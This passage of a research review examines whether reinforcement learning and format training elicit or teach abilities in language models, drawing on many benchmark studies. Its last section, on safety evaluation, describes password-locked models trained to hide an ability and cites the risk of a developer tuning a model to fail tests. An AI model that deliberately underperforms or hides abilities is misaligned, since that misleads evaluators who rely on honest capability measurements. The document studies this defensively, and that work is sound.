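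| Training | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| None, with the sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem, format-only reward | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, true reward | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, format-only reward | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, true reward | 73.6 | 35.9 |

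With the sail problem, the format-only reward produced 80% of the MATH500 gain and two thirds of the average gain. The number of problems made little difference under either reward.

"Format" here involves more than drawing a box around a result. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. By this measure the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost exactly its score from the ordinary grading program, so very few right answers were outside the boxes. Repetition is a more likely problem. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses ended in repeated text, which can prevent a response from ever reaching a result. The model probably had to learn, in large part, to finish its solutions. In the score formula this still belongs to e, the share of known answers that the model can express, though it is a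 larger change than learning a notation.

Repetition may also explain part of the difference between model families. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had less repetition to fix because it had already had instruction training. Only about 2% of its responses were affected, and training on the sail problem with true rewards raised its MATH500 score by only 5 points.

The true reward's extra 7.4 points on MATH500 need another explanation, since the model boxed its results about equally often after both kinds of training. One problem can hardly have taught it much mathematics. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8. But the problem's other steps mattered, because training with true rewards on only the hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048, gave 65.4%, no better than the format-only reward. Practice at solving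 a problem in several steps may have made the model more reliable at a skill it already had, or improved the skill itself.

Changing the answer key to 929725, which the model never produced, still gave a score of 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone. This is expected if no answer ever earned a reward. Changing the key to 4, a wrong answer that is easier to guess, lowered the score, but the model still reached 57.0%.

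With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain needed no training. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised the model's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2%.

### Starting scores that were too low

If a better prompt can add 24 points, the score before training depends heavily on how the model is tested. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning, including the two just described. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model that was well below the one in its developer's release or in standardized tests. Some of the trained models scored lower than the untrained model does when it is tested properly. Chandak and colleagues list possible causes, such as an unsuitable prompt format, poor extraction of answers, the wrong sampling temperature (which controls how random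 the model's choices are) and too low a limit on answer length.

The simple score formula shows how this inflates a gain. On problems that require a written result, the score is roughly k·e. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems (k = 0.7). It scores 49% if a poor prompt lets it express 70% of those solutions (e = 0.7), and 64% if a better prompt lets it express 92% (e = 0.92). Training that only perfects the format raises the score to 70%, which is a gain of 21 points over the poor prompt and 6 over the better one, though the model has learned no mathematics in either case.

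*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested many models under common conditions, puts the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH500, 15 points above the starting score that Shao and colleagues used. Against that baseline, the gain from true rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5, and the format-only model ends a point below it. These corrected gains may be too small, because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores from different test set-ups without retesting the models, and the trained models might also do better under the improved conditions.

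*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the low starting score to the chat template, which was new to the base model. The template sharply lowered the MATH500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly returned to its score without the template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of memory recall, but the recovery alone shows only that the model had adapted to the template.

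The model is oddly sensitive to prompts in general. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward experiment by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Without any training, this prompt improved the score nearly as much as random rewards did.

The program that marks the answers can lower a score too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct MATH500 answers and another in which the answer-extraction method shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points. Any such error in testing Qwen models affects many studies. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, notes in Interconnects that most studies of whether this kind of training works used Qwen 2.5 models.

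A low baseline cannot fully explain the gain, because the model still appears to score several points higher after training on random rewards than it did before training when tested properly. It also doesn't explain how rewards that carry no information could lead a model to repair its format.

### How random rewards can favour what a model already does

Shao and colleagues found a reason why random rewards may have a net effect, even though they push a given answer up as often as down. GRPO can make several updates using the same group of answers, and a rule called *clipping* limits how far these can move the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, for example, once a token's probability has moved further than that in either direction, GRPO ignores any update that would move it further from where it started but still allows updates that move it back.

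In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can rise above 0.6 or fall below 0.4, and in both cases clipping pushes it back towards 0.5. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach because no probability exceeds 1. It can only leave the range by falling below the lower limit, so clipping can only push it upward. On average, tokens that were already very probable become more so, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

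When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or changed the batch sizes so that it never took effect, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Some runs still improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they made clipping the main explanation and wrote that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that the gains are explained by the strength of the model rather than by clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues stress that results with random rewards depend on the training algorithm. If so, a gain from random rewards partly reflects the algorithm, and the lack of a gain is weak evidence that the model had no knowledge to bring out.

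Clipping would at most explain how random rewards strengthen a habit. To raise the score, the habit also has to be a good one.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers before training, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. On average across the rewards tested, 58% of the model's gain came from questions on which it switched from words to code.

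This correlation could arise because the model writes code mainly for problems it finds easy, so the researchers also changed its habit of writing code directly. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 22 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19. When the researchers restricted the format-only reward to answers without Python, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These results make it very likely that the habit caused part of the gain, and they explain why the same training fails on models that write code badly or not at all.

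The habit is only part of the cause. When the researchers combined the wrong-answer reward with the ban on Python, the model gained as much on MATH500 as before, though less on harder tests. True rewards instead improved the model's solutions in words, so after 150 steps it had its highest score even though it wrote code in only 47% of its answers.

The code habit also seems to depend on familiar wording. The model did well when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in common test problems, but it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as a different story. They conclude that the model had seen many solutions with code during pretraining. It may also have seen some of the test problems.

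### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models had seen benchmark problems in pretraining by giving them the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of MATH500 problems, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems, and Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. Qwen very likely saw much of MATH500 in pretraining.

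Results on the two most recent AIME competitions in the random-reward study fit this explanation. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Random rewards raised its 2024 score by 10.2 points, whereas no reward other than the true one changed its 2025 score by more than 4.5 points. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the comparison is rough.

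To test Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it could not have memorized, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random and trained the model on 700 of them. The answers often had many decimal places, so the true reward gave partial credit for coming close. With this reward, the model improved steadily, and its average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding worse answers made performance collapse. The researchers conclude that memorized problems, rather than mathematical strength, explain the gains on MATH500.

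The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Habits that help with word problems are of little use in calculating a long expression. At ten steps, the model's typical token probability was also about 0.5, where clipping has little effect in either direction. Random rewards might have failed here because the model had no strong and useful habit for them to amplify, even if other habits explain part of the gain on MATH500.

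Format can also produce large gains on problems that the model has not memorized. When given the first 60% of each problem in another test, Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest of the text for only 0.4% of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues raised its score on that test from 11.0% to 30.1% just by adding the solved sail problem to the prompt.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong-answer rewards. On MATH500, perplexity fell for the right answers but rose for the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose for both. The researchers take the pattern in Qwen as a sign that the model was linking questions directly to stored answers. They traced the retrieval to layers 18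 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's score on the affected questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there.

The weak point is that Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would also include problems the model could already solve but whose solutions it had failed to finish. The neurons could therefore be partly responsible for completing answers, not only for recalling them. On LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorization, the score still rose slightly, and the same questions improved under true, wrong and random rewards. They attribute this small gain to format and existing ability.

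There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 models memorized MATH500 problems, so their gains on this benchmark are a poor measure of mathematical skill. Such gains can still be elicitation in the strict sense, because the models learned the solutions in pretraining.

### Strong models and weak ones

The remaining explanation is that stronger models gain more from random rewards. As Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes by chance.

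In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts on varied subjects. On the narrow set, random rewards could help if the model already gave right answers a high probability. On the broad set, they reinforced all kinds of behaviour, and the model's output became more random and its abilities declined. The mathematics prompts in the earlier experiments therefore provided information themselves, because they determined which of the model's habits were reinforced.

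Clay and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can go beyond elicitation and teach behaviours that had almost no probability at the start, when the reward gives partial credit for coming close. A plain right-or-wrong reward could not teach a model to produce a sentence it almost never wrote, as we would expect from the model's low response coverage. The partial credit in the arithmetic experiment may likewise have taught Qwen something new.

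Mao and colleagues tested the mechanism based on wrong answers by holding the answers fixed. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, 5 billion tokens into a stage called mid-training, which uses selected, more task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to computer-generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, 16 times over:

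| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint learned more from the answers, regardless of which checkpoint wrote them. Both were trained on the same mistakes with the same rewards, so the number of mistakes rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference. Memorized test questions cannot easily explain it either, because the problems were newly generated. The two checkpoints must differ in what they can learn from the same training.

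The average gains are modest, but they are a fairer measure than the best scores in the table. Random updates raise the scores of some runs and lower those of others, and picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the right answers, which is information the rewards were meant to exclude.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a slightly later checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with the answer in a set form, the score rose to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Because the training contained no problems and no right answers, the best runs can only have strengthened a way of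 responding that the instruction elicited. This is about as close to pure elicitation as an experiment on mathematics can come, although the 68.5% again depends on choosing the best run.

Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages in OLMo-2's training. Early in pretraining, even true rewards hardly help. Later, true rewards work but random ones still have little effect. From the start of mid-training, random rewards can also bring large gains. A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning is a poor indicator of its stage. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

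The first checkpoint in the table had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and the second on only 5 billion more, an increase of about 0.1%. The change in the kind of text probably mattered more than the amount.

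## Subjects that the pretraining data covered poorly

If format training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it should help little in subjects that rarely appeared in the pretraining text. But a low score in a specialised subject doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because the questions may also have an unfamiliar format, like the clinical cases that required an exact diagnosis in a box.

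The two explanations predict different gains from format training. A model that scores 34% on a four-option test has a k·e of 0.12 in the simple score formula. If it knows 60% of the answers but can express only a fifth of them, format training that raises e to 0.95 would lift its score to 68%. If it knows 15% of the answers and already expresses 80% of those, the same training would lift its score only to 36%.

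A large gain therefore suggests that the model's difficulty was with the answer format, provided that the training examples do not supply the answers. A small gain is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the knowledge or may have stored it in a way that it cannot retrieve when questioned, as with the people who had only one synthetic biography. If the model answers well when given a passage that contains the answer, it can handle the format, and its difficulty was in knowing or retrieving the fact.

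### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured exposure to a fact by counting the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Each prompt included four solved examples, so an unfamiliar answer format is unlikely to explain the difference. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the difference isn't simply that questions about rare facts are harder.

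To test whether exposure causes the difference, Kandpal and colleagues pretrained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. This removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but they describe the effect on its overall performance as slight.

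*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same link in Pythia-12B and every other model it tested whose training data is open. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with how often a person or thing appeared in the pretraining text and, less strongly, with how often the particular name used in the question appeared there.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on a single public collection of web pages. They searched the collection for the answers to two sets of questions, Natural Questions (from Google searches) and SQuAD (about Wikipedia passages), and found supporting text for 66% and 71% of them. On the remaining questions, a model with 1.9 billion weights scored only 0.8% and 1.5%. On the supported questions, one model of each size scored as follows, in per cent, with and without a passage from the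 pretraining text that contains the answer:

| Weights | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, with passage | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6 | 46.8 | 11.4 | 46.5 |
| 2.2 billion | 25.0 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

Without a passage, the two larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than fifty documents as on answers found in one to five. The smallest model showed no such trend, and Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorize facts. But it also failed when the answer was in the prompt. A language model that judged the replies found about as few correct answers, so strict marking does not explain the failure. The smallest model evidently could not do the task, so its score without a passage is weak evidence about what it had memorized.

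### Rare facts that a model has stored

Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM results that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match a strong specialised system on questions about rare facts. Tests of recent models make this estimate look too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can usually supply it when the prompt contains the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as *known* if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it without that text. Two of the questions reverse the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it.

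GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first reasoning at length. Popular and less popular facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding, but often by more than 25% in recall. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

Missing knowledge is therefore less likely to explain a frontier model's mistakes about rare facts than a small model's, because the smaller models failed to encode a larger share of those facts. The definitions exaggerate the contrast between encoding and recall, though, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers usually include in pretraining, so even the less popular ones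 were probably in the pretraining data, and the results don't cover subjects that the data left out altogether.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created a gap in the pretraining data on purpose. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the full text, and for the others they first filtered out documents about one specialised scientific subject. The filter was deliberately broad and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, but scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

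On 868 four-option questions about the subject, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one of the filtered models scored 33.9%. The filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, so the researchers trained both models on about 99,000 such questions from MMLU's training data, leaving out any that touched on the subject. The scores rose to 45.6% and 35.8%, which left the gap almost unchanged, at 9.8 points compared with 9.7 before.

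Missing knowledge would explain this result, but an unfamiliar question format would not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used similar training to almost close a 7-point gap between older and newer models on MMLU, but here a 10-point gap stayed the same. With 868 questions, chance could explain the 2-point gains but is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap. Both models had already learned the format well, since the last stage of pretraining included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data with many kinds of multiple-choice question. In the score formula, e was high for both models and the filter had lowered k.

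Even the filtered model's 34% may overstate what it knew. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full version of the test. To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Under sequence scoring, the filtered models were at chance. They did well on another multiple-choice test about the subject when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer, so they were able to read the material and answer in the required form.

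The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the subject itself. They used 305 million tokens of scientific text, in two passes through about 24,000 documents, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, so full recovery would take more than that. This training was also small compared with what the filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, the main stage of pretraining lost about 42 billion tokens, although many had little to do with the subject. More fine-tuning might well have taught the models the subject.

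Fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge much faster than it teaches missing knowledge. Developers sometimes train a finished model not to reveal what it knows about a subject, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo such training. In their experiments, fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles quickly undid one such method, circuit breaking, but did not change the subject scores of models whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude the subject. Because the articles were not about the subject, the suppressed model must already have had the knowledge that came back.

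### Training on other subjects

Reinforcement learning on one subject can raise scores in another, and the pattern of these gains may show which skills a base model already had. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, then tested each model on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and *simulation* (working out what a program does without running it) mostly rose only after training on the same subject.

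Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining covered the first three subjects well and the others poorly, so training brought out existing skill in those three and was more likely to teach new skill in the others. However, they did not measure how much of the pretraining text covered each subject, and difficulty explains part of the pattern. Even within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

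Form may explain another part. The researchers tried to rule this out by continuing each run until scores levelled off, which gave the models time to learn to follow instructions. But the results of their main model, Guru-7B, leave some doubt. They trained it on all six subjects and compared it with three models that other researchers had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics and science:

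| Test | Subject | Same dataset or puzzle type in Guru's training? | Guru-7B | Range of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Tables | Yes | 74.2 | 50.4–54.4 |
| MultiHiertt | Tables | Yes | 44.9 | 31.6–38.1 |
| FinQA | Tables | No | 34.7 | 34.3–37.6 |
| Zebra Puzzle | Logic | Yes | 39.4 | 0.1–1.0 |
| CodeI/O | Simulation | Yes | 15.6 | 5.1–7.1 |
| CRUXEval, finding inputs | Simulation | No | 61.7 | 56.3–69.4 |
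| CRUXEval, finding outputs | Simulation | No | 71.3 | 56.5–65.9 |

On table tasks, Guru-7B was far ahead on the two datasets it had been trained on but no better on FinQA, which it had not. It seems to have learned what particular tests require more than a general skill with tables. On simulation tasks, some of its skill did transfer to finding a program's outputs.

The Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues, shows the most striking difference but is probably the most misleading. Its marking gives partial credit, so even random answers in the required form should earn some points. The other models scored 1% or less, which suggests that they usually failed to give an answer in that form or never reached one. Guru-7B's lead of 38 points therefore probably reflects both form and skill. The same problem affects the finding that Guru-7B could solve puzzles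 that its base model did not solve in many attempts, because more attempts would not have helped the base model much if it had not learned the form.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern. Training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made coding worse. Evidently, pretraining exposure alone does not determine whether training on one subject improves performance on another.

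### How much exposure is enough

Measuring how exposure in pretraining affects reinforcement learning requires control over the whole pretraining text. To get this control, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining text included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in another. The researchers varied how much of the text came from the second setting, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting.

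Reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting, at least when allowed 128 attempts. The threshold was therefore between about 10 million and 100 million tokens of text in that setting. Training probably failed because of low response coverage, since a model that has seen little or no text in a setting writes few correct answers for training to reward.

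At 1%, reinforcement learning did more than elicit a finished skill. The models had never seen a long problem in the second setting, so they had to combine simple steps from that setting with long calculations they had learned in the other. A second experiment separates the two effects more clearly. The researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning. On problems of that length, the model became more likely to succeed at the first attempt but could solve no more problems within 128 attempts, which fits elicitation. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, it could solve more of the longer problems within 128 attempts.

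The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to large models or to other kinds of subjects. Arithmetic in a new setting uses rules that the model already knows, so a few examples help with many problems. But in a subject made up of separate facts, knowing some of them may not help with the rest.

### Languages with little pretraining text

With a poorly covered language, there is an additional possibility, which is that the model knows the fact and the form but cannot read the question well. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, largely from exams in the countries where people speak them, and paired each question with an English translation. They also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge required. Some answers are the same everywhere, as in physics. Others are well-documented facts about a region, such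 as major historical events, or facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices. A further group has answers that vary by country, such as speed limits. The scores for the first three groups, in the original language and then in English, were:

| Model | Same everywhere | Well-documented regional facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
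| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 / 72.1 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 57.0 / 51.0 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 60.1 / 69.7 | 61.6 / 69.7 | 38.8 / 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 / 53.8 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

Translating the questions into English raised Llama 3.1-8B's score by 16 points on those whose answers are the same everywhere, so much of its difficulty had been with the languages. On questions about local facts, translation added only 6 points, bringing the score to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. All the questions had the same form, so form cannot easily explain why the model's scores in English were 18 to 22 points lower on local facts than on the other two kinds of question. The local questions may be harder in other ways, but missing knowledge is the most likely cause.

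The frontier models generally did better in the original languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 12 points lower on local facts when the questions were machine-translated into English. The model may recall these facts better in the language it learned them in, or the translations may have lost some of the meaning.

Romanou and colleagues call a regional question *knowledge-dark* if their models as a group did no better than chance on it in either language. Such questions made up 13.6% of the regional questions, and more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Format training would be least likely to help with knowledge-dark questions, although some of them may just have the wrong answer marked as correct.

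The answer format also caused some trouble. The models had to put the letter of their answer between two markers, and at first the researchers gave no credit for anything else. After looking at the replies, they also accepted a bare letter or an explicit phrase naming the letter. They acknowledge that the scores may still reflect both regional knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. A fair way to separate the two would be to fine-tune each model on questions in the same language whose answers are the same everywhere. If scores on local facts also rose, the format or the language had been lowering the model's scores.

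Among the open models, larger ones scored higher on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, but the gap between English and the original languages did not clearly narrow with size.

### Adding missing knowledge

When a model lacks the knowledge, the most direct remedy is to change its pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to the training questions of chosen tests and pretrains a model on the highest-ranked ones. In experiments with more than 500 models, the method matched the scores of a strong existing selection method with about half the computing power, and it improved results on nine of ten tests. Content probably accounts for much of the gain, since even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, though such text might also teach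 the form of the tests. Focusing on these ten tests somewhat weakened the models' broader abilities.

Developers can also add material later, through mid-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this on the model that had seen problems with 2 to 10 operations. Some versions received only reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Others used the same computing budget for mid-training on worked problems of that length, followed by reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. On problems with 11 to 14, a large share of mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt scores. The model learned longer calculations from the worked problems, but no new facts.

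The synthetic biographies showed that varied wording in the added text matters a great deal for learning facts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* might therefore have learned more from varied restatements of the missing subject than they did from two passes through the same documents.

In retrieval, a search system finds relevant text and puts it in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *NanoKnow*, adding the right passage to the prompt raised the scores of the model with 1.9 billion weights by 27 points on Natural Questions and 35 on SQuAD. The filtered models did well with one relevant abstract in the prompt, whereas 10,000 steps of training on such literature had not restored the knowledge. This is only a rough comparison with fine-tuning, and it is biased towards retrieval because the researchers supplied the right abstract, which a real search may miss. Kandpal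 and colleagues used an ordinary keyword search to add the top three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt. Accuracy improved at every level of exposure, and most for rare facts, although the search was somewhat less successful at finding text about those facts.

Giving a model a passage that contains the answer does not fully make up for a lack of exposure to that answer in pretraining. Gu, Jedidi and Lin found that nanochat models given such a passage still did better on questions whose answers had also been in their pretraining text. Irrelevant passages in the prompt lowered the models' scores, and adding more of them lowered the scores further.

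## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden abilities

A model may do badly on a subject because its pretraining data did not cover the subject, or because the test failed to bring out what the model can do. Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to know which, because a developer may release a model with few safeguards if it scores low. They therefore want to estimate the most a model can do, which a few prompts may not reveal.

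In its guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that runs such tests, gives three reasons to try to improve a model's performance before measuring it. Someone who steals or downloads the model may fine-tune it. Many users will try many prompts, and some may find one that the evaluators missed. The developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests.

If outsiders can get the weights, it matters little whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it, since they can do the same training. The difference matters more when the developer keeps the weights and users can only write prompts. In either case, evaluators need to know how reliably fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has. Researchers test this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it with fine-tuning.

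### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that show an ability only when a password is in the prompt. For programming, the experiment went as follows:

1. Fine-tune a capable model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, on solutions written by GPT-4.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the result.
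3. Train the Deepseek model to give the strong solutions when the prompt contains the password and the weak ones when it does not.
4. Fine-tune this locked model on a few correct solutions without the password, and compare its new score with the score it gets when given the password.

They did the same for competition mathematics, for MMLU, and for critiques, which explain what is wrong with a piece of code. In programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is clear evidence that the training elicited an ability the model already had.

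Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that an option letter gives the model less information than a full solution does and is easier to memorize. The model's critiques never reached the level it showed with the password, probably because reinforcement learning had produced the hidden skill and the model could not imitate the reference critiques well. Fine-tuning on critiques from the strong model instead came very close to that level.

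In one version, the researchers used a format as the lock. They wrote questions and answers in two formats and trained the model to do well in only one. The results were similar. The locked model resembles a base model that knows an answer but cannot give it as a letter, except that the researchers created the locked model's difficulty themselves.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked abilities in others. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, worked as well as training on a mixture. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Fine-tuning could also unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked were not very effective.

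### Poor demonstrations and poor starting points

When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not help. An evaluator who saw only these results would have underestimated the locked model's abilities.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can supply good demonstrations but a program can identify good answers. In one, the model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques. It did worse in mathematics, because imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, meant the model rarely found a right answer to learn from. This problem, low response coverage, affects weak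 base models in the same way. But the imitating model had the ability all along, so a failure of reinforcement learning doesn't show that a model is weak.

These experiments may make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. The researchers specifically trained each model to do the task well and then hid the skill, which probably made it easier to recover. They tested this with a toy task that involved applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

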